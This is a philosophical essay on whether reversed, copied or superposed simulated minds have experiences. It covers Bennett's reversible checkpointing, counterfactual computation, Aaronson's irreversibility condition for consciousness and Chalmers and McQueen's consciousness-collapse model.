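To carry a memory back, the operators have to copy it somewhere that they don't reverse. Suppose they copy the third memory cell onto a notepad at time 3, then run the automaton backwards until time 6. The counter and memory are at 0 again, but the notepad holds a 1. If they let the automaton read the notepad and start again, it can predict the third coin. This isn't a return to the state at time 0, because the notepad was blank then.

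A classical coin can be copied without disturbing it. But if the third coin is a qubit in an equal superposition, a notepad that records its value ruins the interference test, just as a too-informative note would have done in Deutsch's experiment. A note with only partial information about the value weakens the interference less. Suppose v is the overlap between the notepad's two possible states, where 1 means that they are identical and 0 means that a measurement can always tell them apart. After the reversal, the qubit passes the test with probability (1 + v)/2, and the best possible guess at its value from the notepad is right with probability (1 + √(1 − v²))/2. With v = 0.8, the guess is right 80% of the time and the qubit passes 90% of the time. A mind on a quantum computer can therefore keep some information about what it saw, but the more it keeps, the weaker the interference.

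### Rewinding compared with restoring a backup

The operators of a classical machine could reach the same final state more simply by saving the automaton's state at time 0 and overwriting the current state with it at time 3. The automaton can't distinguish this from a reversal. But overwriting erases information, which releases some heat. It also skips the intermediate states, so there is no second pass through them that might be experienced. *NREVERSAL of Fortune*, which proposes a programming language whose basic operations are all reversible, points out that saved checkpoints take time to copy and space to store, while a reversible machine can undo its work without them.

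People running a mind on a quantum computer may have to reverse the computation to return the mind to an earlier state. The no-cloning theorem states that no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state, so they can't back up the mind partway through its thoughts. They can prepare the starting state again if they know how, or they can run the mind backwards.

Aaronson mentions reversing the computation and restoring a backup as ways to undo the torture of a simulated mind, and calls the reversal "untorture". The two could be very different morally. If a backward run repeats the experience, untorture is a second torture, and restoring the backup would be kinder. Neither method makes the first torture painless, unless the reversal somehow removes an experience that has already happened.

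### What each answer assumes

The backward run repeats the same thoughts only if the order of the machine's states doesn't matter. One reason to think it doesn't is that the automaton's memory at time 4 holds the first two coins in their original order, as it did at time 2. If a person's sense of time running forwards comes from what they remember at each moment, every moment of the backward run would feel like part of a forward one. But if experience depends only on individual states, it becomes hard to explain why the machine has to run at all, and why storing a mental state on a disk doesn't produce an experience too. Aaronson raises that worry about simulations in general.

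The view that reversal alters the experience must specify which order matters. It can't be the direction of time, since the laboratory clock runs forwards throughout. The philosopher Prosser (2007), in *Could We Experience the Passage of Time?*, argues that the passage of time could not affect experience anyway, because physical events fix what we experience and the laws governing those events refer only to which are earlier and later. On his view the backward run might feel different because the same events come in the opposite order, but not because it goes against a flow of time. Prosser discusses the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that a world without passage would contain no time, only an extra dimension of space. Even if Maudlin is right, passage can't explain a difference between the two halves of the run, because time passes during both.

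A computational theory of mind might not need temporal order. Pruss (2020), in *timeless flow of consciousness*, imagines perfectly rigid, frictionless gears that carry out a lifetime's computation with one turn of a crank. All the intermediate results appear at once, but some still explain others, and Pruss suggests that this explanatory order could be enough for a mental life. A backward run also reverses the explanatory order, since the state at time 3 now explains the state at time 4. The backward half therefore doesn't repeat the forward half, whether what matters is order in time or order of explanation.

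Functionalists have a further reason to doubt that the backward run repeats the original experience. On their view, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes flinching and unpleasant memories. In the backward run, the unpleasant memory comes first, then the state that was pain, and then an uninjured hand. The individual operations may be the same, but the long causal chains that define pain are missing. Functionalism also gives no reason to expect a different experience in its place.

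A backward run is more than a recording because its parts still act on one another, so changing one bit halfway would change what follows. Gidon, Aru and Larkum explore functionalism by simulating a simple computation in an artificial subject's brain, recording every neuron's activity, and replaying the signals. In a pure replay, the recording determines what each neuron does, whatever its neighbours are doing. Someone who thinks recordings are not experienced could therefore still think that reversed computations are.

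The claim that nothing is experienced, even during the forward computation, assumes that only the net effect matters. But in practice, computing and then uncomputing usually leaves something behind, because the operators copy out the answer before reversing. In the forum discussion *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, one participant describes an emulated person who proves a theorem. The operators record what is on the paper and reverse everything else. The world then has a new proof, and it would be odd if copying it determined whether there had been a thinker.

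Luke Somers presses a similar point in a comment on Aaronson's talk. Alice, a simulated person, dumps the waste information from her thinking into a simulated room. A quantum coin toss then decides whether the room's contents escape into space or the operators reverse the whole simulation. Up to the toss, the events are the very same events, so Somers calls it nonsense to say that Alice was conscious in one case and not the other. This seems right as an objection to the net-effect argument. (Aaronson's own reason for denying consciousness to such systems is that they *could* be reversed, whether or not anyone does it.)

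The forward half seems to be ordinary simulated thought, as conscious as any other simulation. The argument that the backward half repeats the experience depends on the snapshot view, which has unattractive consequences. The argument that it produces a new experience rests only on the fact that the order is different.

### Eight segments, twenty-seven runs

Reversible computers make the question of repetition more practical. The basic method, from Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, needs a log as long as the computation. In 1989 he published a method that saves memory by running much of the computation several times.

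Suppose a program simulates eight hours of someone's life, and the machine can store a checkpoint, a full record of the mind's state, at the end of any hour. To add a checkpoint, the machine starts from the previous one, simulates the hour while logging each step, copies the result, and runs the hour backwards to clear the log. To remove a checkpoint without erasing information, it repeats the same steps, and the second copy cancels the first, just as a second controlled-NOT undoes the first. The machine therefore needs the previous checkpoint to remove one as well as to add one.

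Reaching hour 4 takes nine runs: add 1, add 2, remove 1, add 3, add 4, remove 3, add 1, remove 2, remove 1. Only the start and checkpoint 4 remain. Nine more runs go from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 8 in the same way. Undoing the first nine in reverse order then removes checkpoint 4, which takes another nine runs. The total is 27, or 3³ runs for 2³ segments. The machine never holds more than four checkpoints besides the start. Storing all eight and then removing seven would take only 15 runs but need space for twice as many checkpoints.

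The runs are very unevenly spread:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If forward passes are experienced and backward passes aren't, the simulated person lives the first hour eight times and the last hour once. If both are experienced, these numbers double. If a forward pass and its reversal cancel out, the person lives none of the eight hours, yet the machine ends up with a mind that remembers all of them. That is another reason to distrust the net-effect argument.

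The imbalance grows with the length of the program. With 1,024 segments, the machine makes 59,049 runs and goes through the first segment 1,024 times. The person would never know, because each run of the first hour starts from the same state and contains no memory of the others. The number of runs also depends on how much memory the machine has, so the amount of memory could affect how often the person lives through their first hour. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* treats checkpoints as pebbles on a line and finds that, among all strategies of this kind, Bennett's simulates the most steps for a given amount of extra memory. In *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi prove a range of trade-offs between Bennett's method and one that needs hardly any extra memory but takes exponentially longer.

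Whether eight identical runs make eight experiences is a question about duplicated minds in general. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in exactly the same state and contrasts Duplication, the view that there are two experiences, with Unification, the view that there is one experience with two physical bases. He favours Duplication, largely because Unification would imply that copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, and that in an infinite universe, where chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, nobody could ever cause or prevent an experience.

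Unification would also undermine evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will by chance measure the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 K when it is really 2.7 K. A reading of 2.7 K is good evidence because far more observers get the correct reading than the wrong one. Under Unification, each distinct experience counts only once, so that difference disappears.

On a mailing list, Bruno (2008) called the ethical argument "wishful thinking" and said that ethics survives because some histories are common and others rare. The argument from evidence seems harder to dismiss, because without some way of counting repeated observations we would lose our reasons for believing the cosmology. Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagines surgeons exchanging two identical brains piece by piece until the brains have switched sides of the operating table.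 Zuboff concludes that a person who was one of them must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, however we describe the exchange.

Bostrom counts one computer as two when each part could respond separately to different inputs. Bennett's repeated runs pass this test because the operators could alter the mind's state during one run without affecting an earlier one. Under Duplication, the first hour of experience therefore happens at least eight times. Duplication doesn't settle whether the backward passes are experienced, since a backward pass is not a copy of a forward one.

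A classical machine built from reversible gates could do all of this too, but its operators could instead keep the log, or erase it and accept the heat that releases. Operators of a quantum computer have to uncompute the log if they want interference, so the puzzle is harder for them to avoid.

### The Vaidman brain

Aaronson's "Vaidman brain" has no classical counterpart. It adapts a thought experiment by Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman, in which a physicist can sometimes discover that a bomb is live without setting it off, even though a single photon would detonate it. Richard Jozsa's *Quantum Effects in Algorithms* replaced the bomb with a computer and argued that one can sometimes learn what the computer would output even though it never runs. In Aaronson's version, the computer simulates a brain, and the output is the brain's answer to a yes-or-no question.

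*Counterfactual Computation* (Mitchison and Jozsa, 2000) gives the full protocol. It uses a switch qubit, which starts at |off⟩, and an output qubit, which starts at |0⟩. When the switch is on, the computer simulates the brain, sets the output to 1 for "yes" or leaves it at 0 for "no", and uncomputes the rest. The operators choose a number of rounds N and set θ = π/2N. In each round, they rotate the switch by θ, give the computer time to run, and measure the output.

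If the answer is "yes", the first round produces

cos θ |off⟩|0⟩ + sin θ |on⟩|1⟩

With probability cos²θ, the measurement gives 0 and leaves the switch fully off, so the next round starts afresh. The chance of getting 0 in all N rounds is (cos²θ)ᴺ. With 100 rounds, θ is 0.9 degrees and this chance is 97.6%, so the chance that the brain ran is about 2.4%. The chance that the brain ran is roughly π²/(4N), so doubling the number of rounds roughly halves it.

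If the answer is "no", the output is 0 whether or not the computer ran, so measuring it doesn't reveal whether the computer ran. The small rotations therefore add up, and after 100 rounds the switch is fully on. If the operators then measure the switch and find it off, the answer must be "yes", and they have learned this without ever finding that the computer had run.

The procedure reduces how much the brain runs only when the answer is "yes". For a "no", the chance of finding the switch on in round k would be sin²(kθ), and these chances add up to 50.5 over the 100 rounds. By that measure, a brain that answers "no" runs about two thousand times as much as one that answers "yes". Mitchison and Jozsa prove that in general, the probability of learning a "yes" without running the computer and the probability of learning a "no" without running it can't add up to more than 1. This is because nothing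 can depend on the answer the computer would have given while it stays off, so the "yes" and "no" results learned this way are separate outcomes in one set of possibilities whose probabilities total 1.

A later protocol by Onur Hosten and colleagues seemed to beat the limit. Mitchison and Jozsa, in *The limits of counterfactual computation*, showed that it gave only one of the outputs without running the computer. Hosten, Rakher and Barreiro, in *Counterfactual computation revisited*, accepted this under the existing definition of a computer not running, but proposed a different one. This disagreement over a photon passing through a box of circuits suggests that it would be hard to settle whether a mind was switched on.

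Musser (2019), in *Schrödinger's Zombie*, reports the physicist Adam Brown's argument that the operators get the mind's answer without creating its experience. In his view, the counterfactual mind is a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a conscious being but has no inner life. Brown also applies the one-sided limit to the question of whether a simulated life would turn out badly. The operators can arrange to get a "yes" without running the simulation, so that (almost) only the happy lives ever run. Stuart (2021), in *Outside the Box*, describes a related project by Patrick Hayden on Newcomb's paradox, in which a player chooses boxes after a computer has predicted the choice. Some people argue that the player should act as if they might be the computer's simulation. Hayden replies that the computer could learn the choice without creating a conscious copy. Because of the one-sided limit,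 it could do this reliably for only one of the two choices.

These conclusions depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. If measurement collapses the state, then in 97.6% of cases the "yes" brain never ran, and there is no more reason to think it had an experience than to think a switched-off computer did. On a many-worlds view, the brain did run, because each round creates a branch of small weight in which the computer ran, the output read 1 and the operators stopped. Mitchison and Jozsa say that what happened in another world is of no consequence to us, which is fair if the aim is to avoid being blown up by a bomb but less reassuring if the aim is to avoid causing suffering.

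In the comments on his talk, Aaronson considers using the protocol to learn whether an action would hurt people, without hurting simulated people in the process. If experience counts in proportion to its probability, 100 rounds cause about 2.4% as much suffering as one full run. A fractional amount of suffering is less strange if, as Bostrom holds, unreliable classical computers can produce fractional quantities of experience. But if all that matters is whether the simulation runs in some branch, the simulated people suffer 100 times, which is much worse than running the program once.

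Aaronson also asks whether the entire system might be conscious, rather than only the small part of the quantum state in which the simulation runs. Musser similarly suggests that preparing the computer may already count as running it, because the computation lies in the machine's structure. That would explain how a brain that never ran could supply a correct answer. But it would also make every programmed but idle computer count as having run, the same problem the snapshot view had with minds stored on a disk.

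## Aaronson's proposal that consciousness requires irreversible records

The puzzles about reversed minds and the Vaidman brain disappear if minds that operators can run backwards have no experience. Aaronson explored a view with this consequence in his 2014 talk. He accepts that any suitably organized chunk of matter could be conscious, provided that it keeps irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records as an intrinsic part of how it works. In a brain, this might happen when the random opening of a few ion channels decides whether a neuron fires, and the firing has effects that nobody could ever undo. A mind on an error-corrected quantum computer would fail this condition, because the machine works only if no record of the mind's thoughts escapes.

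Aaronson presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient. Stars and asteroids constantly produce decoherence, and he doesn't suggest that they are conscious. He also doesn't think that consciousness causes decoherence, or that the brain is a quantum computer. In an interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, he agreed with a common criticism of Penrose's theory, that decoherence makes a quantum-computing brain extremely unlikely.

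Aaronson admits that he has no argument from first principles that he finds convincing. His case is that one speculative assumption would resolve a long list of puzzles about copied, encrypted and reversed minds, and he says he proposes it less from conviction than because he thinks it deserves a hearing. A commenter called CS distrusted this way of arguing. CS pointed out that puzzles about how many copies of yourself to count also arise for brains in vats, which might well satisfy Aaronson's condition, so ruling out digital minds removes only some of the puzzles. Aaronson agreed, but replied that copyable minds make them vastly worse, because you can't refuse to count yourself among observers whose experiences are exactly the same as yours. His reply is fair, but it gives us more reason to hope that the condition is true than evidence that it is.

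### Why ordinary computers fail as well

Aaronson thinks a laptop doesn't qualify under his proposal. Its heat shows that it produces plenty of decoherence, but the decoherence plays no part in what it computes. An outsider could read the voltages in its transistors without damaging it, load the same values into a second laptop, and predict everything the first one would do. Aaronson calls this a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a large-scale description that an outsider could obtain without destroying the system and that predicts its behaviour extremely well, with quantum effects entering only as random noise of known statistics. A Geiger counter has one too, because although two counters pointed at identical sources click at different moments, an outsider can calculate the probabilities of the clicks.

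The condition therefore rules out far more than superposed minds. An isolated quantum computer fails because nothing in it becomes a lasting record, and an ordinary computer fails because its microscopic events give its behaviour, at most, a well-understood random input. Today's language models would also fail, since they run on ordinary computers and anyone with the files can copy them exactly. One can accept this and still think highly of their abilities, and Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Metaphysical Spouting’ Category*, objects to people who dismiss them as "slop" or "garbage".

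Aaronson considers it a wide-open scientific question whether the brain has an abstraction layer. Processes inside the cell constantly disturb neurons, and neuroscientists often model these disturbances as random noise. If they are only noise, nanobots might one day scan a brain and build a copy that behaves like the original, apart from random quantum differences. Aaronson says he would abandon the view in that case. But if a person's choices depend partly on the quantum states of particular molecules, the no-cloning theorem would make the scan fail. The view isn't specific to biology. Engineers could build an AI whose parts were as exposed to microscopic accidents as neurons are, and it might be conscious, but they couldn't produce identical units.

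Aaronson needs a stronger kind of unpredictability than the no-cloning theorem provides. Nobody can copy the unknown state of a single atom, but if the atom came from a known source, physicists can study the source and work out the odds of whatever the atom will do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) therefore asks for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can reliably express even as probabilities. A "freebit" is a qubit whose state is uncertain in this sense. In the comments on his talk, Aaronson explains that the fluctuations that supply freebits must be left over from the very early universe, since observers could in principle trace any later one back to its source and learn its statistics. On this picture, the brain sometimes amplifies a freebit into a decision, and nobody outside can give even the odds of what the person will do.

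The 2013 essay is about freedom, by which Aaronson means this kind of unpredictability. He thinks free will is largely outside science. He describes the essay as model-building and remains sceptical of the result, which he says would be refuted by a demonstration that outsiders can predict human brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator. Such predictability seems quite likely, since ordinary thermal noise would produce irreversible records just as well as freebits would, and its statistics are well understood. If thermal noise is the brain's only source of randomness, then by Aaronson's standard a brain has no more freedom than the laptop.

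### Verdicts on particular minds

If Aaronson's condition is right, a person simulated on a quantum computer with error correction has no experience, whether or not the operators reverse the simulation. The operators of a Vaidman brain would therefore harm nobody. Deutsch's observer wouldn't be conscious either, so its note wouldn't report an experience.

Under Aaronson's proposal, Everettians can still say that decoherence splits minds. Their Copenhagen opponents in the dispute over many worlds can say that no experiment will ever reveal the splitting, because anyone who could recombine the branches of a supposed mind could conclude that it wasn't conscious.

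Suppose a company offers to scan your brain, email the file to Mars, build a copy there and painlessly kill the original. Aaronson would refuse. The copy could have your memories and temperament, and might even be conscious, but its microscopic state would have no direct causal link to yours, so you shouldn't expect to wake up as the copy. Quantum teleportation would transfer your actual state to Mars and destroy the original in the process, so two copies of you would never exist at once.

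Under Aaronson's proposal, simulating a brain three times and taking a majority vote creates three minds only if the runs involve different sets of irreversible events. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a simulated brain could run in a form that looks like gibberish to anyone without the key. Aaronson doubts that such a simulation could satisfy his condition for consciousness, because the microscopic events it would have to amplify aren't encrypted and would leak information.

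Aaronson's condition also addresses the problem of Boltzmann brains. If the universe lasts forever as nearly empty space, there is a tiny chance at any time that a random fluctuation will resemble a living brain with false memories. Given infinite time, such brains would vastly outnumber ordinary ones, so you should apparently expect to be one. Under Aaronson's condition they aren't conscious, so you can't be one. One commenter asked about a larger fluctuation that lasts long enough to make its own records. Aaronson cites the argument of Kim Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack that empty space would stay in one unchanging state, and that a chance of finding a brain there if somebody looked doesn't mean a brain exists when nobody looks. He adds that no such fluctuation would have a causal connection to the early universe, so it would contain no freebits.

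The freebit reply works, but it makes consciousness depend on a system's history. It implies that a fluctuation containing a perfect replica of the Earth and everyone on it would contain no experience, whatever those people said to one another.

### Reviving Schrödinger's cat

Schrödinger's cat is in a sealed box with a device that may or may not kill it, and after a while quantum theory describes the cat as a superposition of alive and dead. People who tell the story like to joke about ethics boards. Aaronson claims that there is no cruelty in it. To prove that the cat was in a superposition, the experimenters have to make the two parts interfere, so they need an operation U on the live cat and an operation V on the dead one that bring both to a common state. Applying V and then U in reverse would take a dead cat to a live one:

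|dead⟩ → |common⟩ → |alive⟩

Killing normally means doing something irreversible, and experimenters with this much control have not done that.

Steane's point that the interference test would sometimes revive a dead cat is an old one: Yakir Aharonov and Daniel Rohrlich put the chance at one half. Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020), in *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, proved a stronger result. Write

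|+⟩ = (|alive⟩ + |dead⟩)/√2

|−⟩ = (|alive⟩ − |dead⟩)/√2

and suppose that a quantum circuit can tell these apart, setting a flag qubit to 0 for |+⟩ and to 1 for |−⟩. A dead cat is the same thing as (|+⟩ − |−⟩)/√2. Run the circuit on it, flip the sign of the part in which the flag is 1, and run the circuit backwards. The cat is now in the state

(|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2 = |alive⟩

The sign flip is a single gate. Anyone who can detect the superposition can therefore revive the cat with certainty, using the detector twice and one more gate. (The same steps kill a live cat.)

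Conversely, an experimenter who can swap "alive" with "dead" can distinguish |+⟩ from |−⟩. The experimenter prepares a control qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and performs the swap only if the control is 1. The swap leaves |+⟩ unchanged but turns |−⟩ into −|−⟩, and the minus sign ends up on the control qubit, where a Hadamard gate reveals it.

Even an imperfect ability to detect the superposition gives some ability to revive the cat. A detector that accepts |+⟩ 60% of the time and |−⟩ 50% of the time has an advantage of 0.1, and the same procedure then revives the cat with a probability of at least 0.1², or 1%. In the other direction, being able to swap two states doesn't always make it possible to detect their superposition. The exception is an operation that turns |alive⟩ into |dead⟩ but |dead⟩ into −|alive⟩. For some pairs of states, this kind of swap is easy while detecting the superposition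 is exponentially hard. Edward Witten pointed out that the exception doesn't apply to cats, because it's easy to tell a live cat from a dead one and so to correct the sign whenever the cat is alive.

Aaronson and colleagues conclude that if reviving a dead cat is infeasible, then so is detecting a superposition of the cat alive and dead, and we might as well treat the cat as decohered. "Alive" and "dead" here specify the exact state of every atom, so the theorem is about reviving one particular cat in one particular condition. Skotiniotis, Dür and Sekatski (2017), in *Macroscopic superpositions require tremendous measurement devices*, identified a separate obstacle. The measuring device has to be quadratically bigger than the superposition, which for a cat means a device the size of the Earth. They also found that superpositions of how a system's parts are arranged relative to one another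 avoid this requirement.

The theorem also applies to Wigner's friend. If Wigner can detect that his friend is in a superposition, he can also turn a friend who saw 0 into a friend who saw 1. The theorem therefore shows how much power the operators of a superposed mind would have over it, but it concerns circuit size and doesn't settle whether the mind has experiences. The cat argument covers only the cat's death, not any terror it felt beforehand.

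Members of Aaronson's audience asked whether destroying every physical record of an atrocity would mean that it had never happened, and many were surprised that he was willing to say yes. He stressed that this would take far more than burning books and silencing witnesses, because the air, the soil and the light leaving the Earth would still carry traces. Removing those would mean running history backwards. Nobody has to be able to read the records. If a supernova destroyed the Earth and the planet's last faint signals never reached anyone, everything that people had suffered would still have been real.

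### Sealed universes, stray photons and mirrors

Decoherence is reversible in principle, and a commenter called francis pointed out that physicists sometimes reverse it in the laboratory. Aaronson agrees, so he looks for irreversibility in cosmology. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves the Earth is heading for a horizon from which it can never return. The region we could ever reach is therefore an open system, even though quantum theory holds everywhere.

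If a perfect boundary enclosed the solar system, as in Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*, records would bounce around inside it and, given long enough, all the branches would recombine, infinitely many times. Physicists call such a sealed world anti-de Sitter space. On Aaronson's condition, nobody inside would be conscious. Asked in effect whether cosmologists could show that we had never been conscious by discovering that our universe is like this, he answers, "No, that's stupid." The discovery would instead show that his condition was wrong.

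Luke Somers, who devised the case of Alice and her simulated room, suggests a local version of the proposal. Alice chokes on her waste when the room runs out of blank memory to hold it, just as the inhabitants of a sealed solar system would die of their own waste heat long before any branches recombined. Somers sees no reason to deny that they are conscious before then. This version still connects consciousness to the arrow of time but no longer depends on the distant future. However, it gives up the verdict Aaronson wanted on quantum computers, because Alice runs on one and counts as conscious while she has blank memory left, even if her operators later reverse everything.

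Somers's version seems more plausible, because it's hard to see why light crossing a horizon billions of years from now should matter to whether somebody is in pain today. Aaronson acknowledges that we might have to look billions of years ahead to be certain whether something meets his condition. He thinks this is less bad than it sounds, because consciousness presumably plays no causal role in the fundamental laws of physics, so those laws wouldn't have to depend on future events.

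A commenter called wolfgang asked whether an isolated quantum computer would suddenly become conscious if it leaked one photon into space. Aaronson replied that decoherence isn't sufficient for consciousness, and that a single photon carries away too little information to matter. In response, wolfgang imagined that enough photons leave the machine to satisfy Aaronson's condition, but that a radioactive device randomly determines whether a mirror in their path reflects them back or lets them go forever. It would be odd if the decay settled whether the machine had been conscious a moment earlier. A participant in *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* described a cat that grows up in a sealed box and can open it by pressing a switch, which raises the possibility that the cat's later choice settles whether it has been conscious all along.

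Aaronson called the mirror question superb and answered that the computer isn't conscious in either case, because the set-up would have allowed the operators to restore its isolation, whether or not they did. On this answer, consciousness no longer depends on a later random event, but the condition for it has changed. In his talk, consciousness required only that the records escape for good, as they do when the mirror lets the photons go. His reply adds the requirement that no one could have brought them back.

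Human beings might fail that stricter test. If aliens could use mirrors to seal off the Earth without cutting up anybody's brain, we would never have been conscious, even if the aliens never came. Aaronson accepts this implication and says that, since we are conscious, his view would then be false. He expects that any real mirrors would disintegrate or leak long before the branches recombined.

### A machine that pleads for its life

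In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson sets out the moral argument against conditions for consciousness like his own. If somebody seems to have feelings and pleads for mercy, it would be monstrous to ignore them because of their skin colour, and a brain made of semiconductors seems no better an excuse.

Aaronson replied in 2014 that reversibility, unlike skin colour, changes what it means to harm something. You can't permanently kill a program that has a backup. He also suspects that once we could examine such a machine, we would come to see it as no more conscious than a book. A second copy run with the same inputs would beg in exactly the same words, and we could see why from its code. The point about backups, like the cat argument, applies to killing the machine but not to hurting it. Being able to predict a plea also doesn't make it insincere. A parent who knows exactly when a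 child will cry doesn't conclude that the child isn't upset.

A commenter called N raised a related problem. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of a person would talk about consciousness just as the person does. If the simulation isn't conscious, then people's reasons for talking about consciousness seem to have nothing to do with being conscious. Aaronson grants that the simulation would be equally eloquent. Dan Haffey then proposed an experiment to raise simulated minds without ever mentioning consciousness to them and see whether they came up with the idea themselves.

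Aaronson suggested raising two groups of programs, one that believes its members are ordinary humans and one that knows its members are programs anyone can copy. If neither group took any interest in consciousness, that would be evidence that something about our physical make-up matters. If both groups wrote the same range of things about it that people do, that would severely weaken his view. He expects the group that believes it is human to write books about consciousness like ours, and the other group's opinions to change almost beyond recognition. But that result wouldn't favour his view much, because learning that they can be copied could change what programs say about their minds whether or not they are conscious.

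A commenter, David C, asked Aaronson whether, if aliens proved that they could copy, predict and rewind him, he would agree that neither their ethics nor ours need have any concern for him. Aaronson said yes. He would tell the aliens that he still felt like a unique locus of consciousness, but that they had shown him how mistaken he could be about his own mind, and he would ask them to keep a backup. David C disagreed, and rejected any account of consciousness that allowed for the possibility that he, David C, wasn't conscious.

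Aaronson is also content with a relative version, in which the aliens shouldn't regard us as conscious but we should still regard one another as conscious. On that version, the only facts about consciousness are facts about who should regard whom as conscious. This may be a workable rule for deciding whom to protect, but it is much harder to accept as a theory of experience, because whether someone is in pain doesn't seem to depend on who can copy them.

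## Chalmers and McQueen's theory that consciousness collapses superpositions

On Aaronson's proposal, a mind that its operators can keep in superposition has no experience. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, the philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen instead explore the possibility that such a mind does have experiences, which prevent it from staying superposed for long. They don't endorse the theory, and both have considerable sympathy for many-worlds views. They want to find out whether anyone can develop Eugene Wigner's old idea, that consciousness causes collapse, into proper physics.

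*The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios* (2025) recounts Wigner's 1961 article, in which a friend either sees a flash or doesn't, and gives a definite yes or no when asked. Wigner called it absurd to describe his friend as superposed before he answers, because that implied "a state of suspended animation". He could have avoided the problem by denying that his friend was conscious, but he called that "an unnatural attitude, approaching solipsism" (quoted in *Wigner61a*, a page of extracts from the article). He concluded that the equations of quantum mechanics can't be linear for conscious beings. Freire reads this as a research programme to find the non-linear equation (*Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy in the Research on the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, 2005).

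Like the note in Deutsch's experiment, the friend's testimony can't settle the matter, because a superposed friend would answer just as an ordinary one would and deny having been in suspended animation. That leaves the intuition that a superposed experience makes no sense.

Wigner later gave the view up. Mackintosh (2019), in *Wigner's friend in context*, notes that the article first appeared in an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" and cites the physicist Leslie Ballentine's confirmation that Wigner publicly disavowed it. According to *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena* (2020), Wigner came to think the view's solipsism was reason enough to reject it. He also credited Dieter Zeh's work on decoherence with persuading him that he had been wrong to treat large objects as isolated. That objection is weaker for a mind on an error-corrected quantum computer.

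### Why a strict ban fails

David Albert objected in 1992 that Wigner's idea wasn't a genuine physical theory, because its predictions depend on the word "conscious", which has no precise meaning. Chalmers and McQueen reply that a mathematical theory of consciousness could define the word precisely. They still need a rule for when collapse happens.

Suppose an electron is in a superposition of two places and a detector measures its position. If the detector isn't conscious, it becomes entangled with the electron. When a person looks at the detector, the superposition spreads through the eye and the early visual system until it reaches whatever brain states correspond to experience. On this theory, these states resist superposition, so the entire chain collapses to one outcome, with the usual quantum probabilities.

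The simplest rule would be a law that conscious states can never be superposed, even for an instant. This leads to what Chalmers and McQueen call the Zeno problem, after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. Imagine waking up as a qubit that turns steadily from |asleep⟩ to |awake⟩. Along the way its state is

cos θ |asleep⟩ + sin θ |awake⟩

with θ growing from 0 to 90 degrees. If nothing interferes, the sleeper wakes. Now suppose that collapses interrupt the turn at evenly spaced moments. As with the small rotations in the Vaidman brain, each collapse almost always returns the state to its starting point. The chance that the sleeper never wakes is 78% for 10 collapses, 97.6% for 100 and 99.75% for 1,000. A law that never permits a superposition is the limit of infinitely many collapses, and under it nobody ever wakes up. If the early universe contained no consciousness,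 none could ever have appeared.

Physicists have observed the effect behind this argument. *On the foundations of quantum theory* (2018) describes an experiment in which continuous imaging with a laser stopped cold atoms from tunnelling. *The Minimal Modal Interpretation of Quantum Theory* (2014) points out that real measurements take time, so nobody measures a system strictly continuously and the paradox never fully arises. This avoids the problem for ordinary measurements, but not for a fundamental law that forbids superpositions at every instant.

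### Collapse as a gambling game

Chalmers and McQueen therefore let conscious states enter superpositions but make the superpositions unstable. They adapt a model by the physicist Philip Pearle, in which superpositions of different arrangements of mass gradually collapse. Pearle compares the process to two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar on each toss of a fair coin until one has all the money. The first gambler wins 60% of the time. In the model, the squared amplitudes of the parts of a superposition similarly fluctuate at random until one reaches 1 and the others reach 0. Each part's chance of remaining is the probability that ordinary quantum theory gives it.

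Chalmers and McQueen replace arrangements of mass with conscious states. In the simplest version, the rule assigns a number a to each conscious state, and interference between states 1 and 2 fades by a factor e^(−Γt) over a time t, where

Γ = (ω/2)(a₁ − a₂)²

The constant ω sets the overall speed of collapse, and only experiments could determine it. Because the difference is squared, a superposition of two states a tenth as far apart collapses a hundredth as fast.

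The gradual rule avoids the Zeno problem because a sleeper can wake through a series of similar states, and each small superposition lasts long enough for ordinary evolution to complete the step. Even collapse much faster than ordinary evolution only slows a change, in proportion to the collapse rate. The first conscious system could also arise. Superpositions containing a little consciousness would form repeatedly, and most would at first collapse to unconsciousness, until an unlikely collapse produced a little consciousness.

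ω still has to fall in a suitable range, because collapse that is too fast stops minds from changing, while collapse that is too slow leaves people's observations without definite results. Collapse also tends to create energy, which limits how often it can happen. Chalmers and McQueen leave open whether any value of ω satisfies all these conditions.

If collapse is fast, large superpositions of experience are rare and brief, but everyone may constantly be in small ones, between nearly identical states or with a tiny amplitude for one part. Superposed minds would then already exist, and a quantum computer could not sustain a large superposition of experience. If collapse is slow, large superpositions of human experience could be common. Chalmers and McQueen admit that this is hard to reconcile with introspection and weakens the case for preferring their theory to Everett's.

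### Integrated information and the two-unit system

The model needs a theory that lists the possible conscious states and measures how different they are. Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory (IIT) as an example, without assuming it is true. IIT assigns each system a number, Φ, that measures its amount of consciousness, and a mathematical structure, which they call a Q-shape, that describes what the experience is like.

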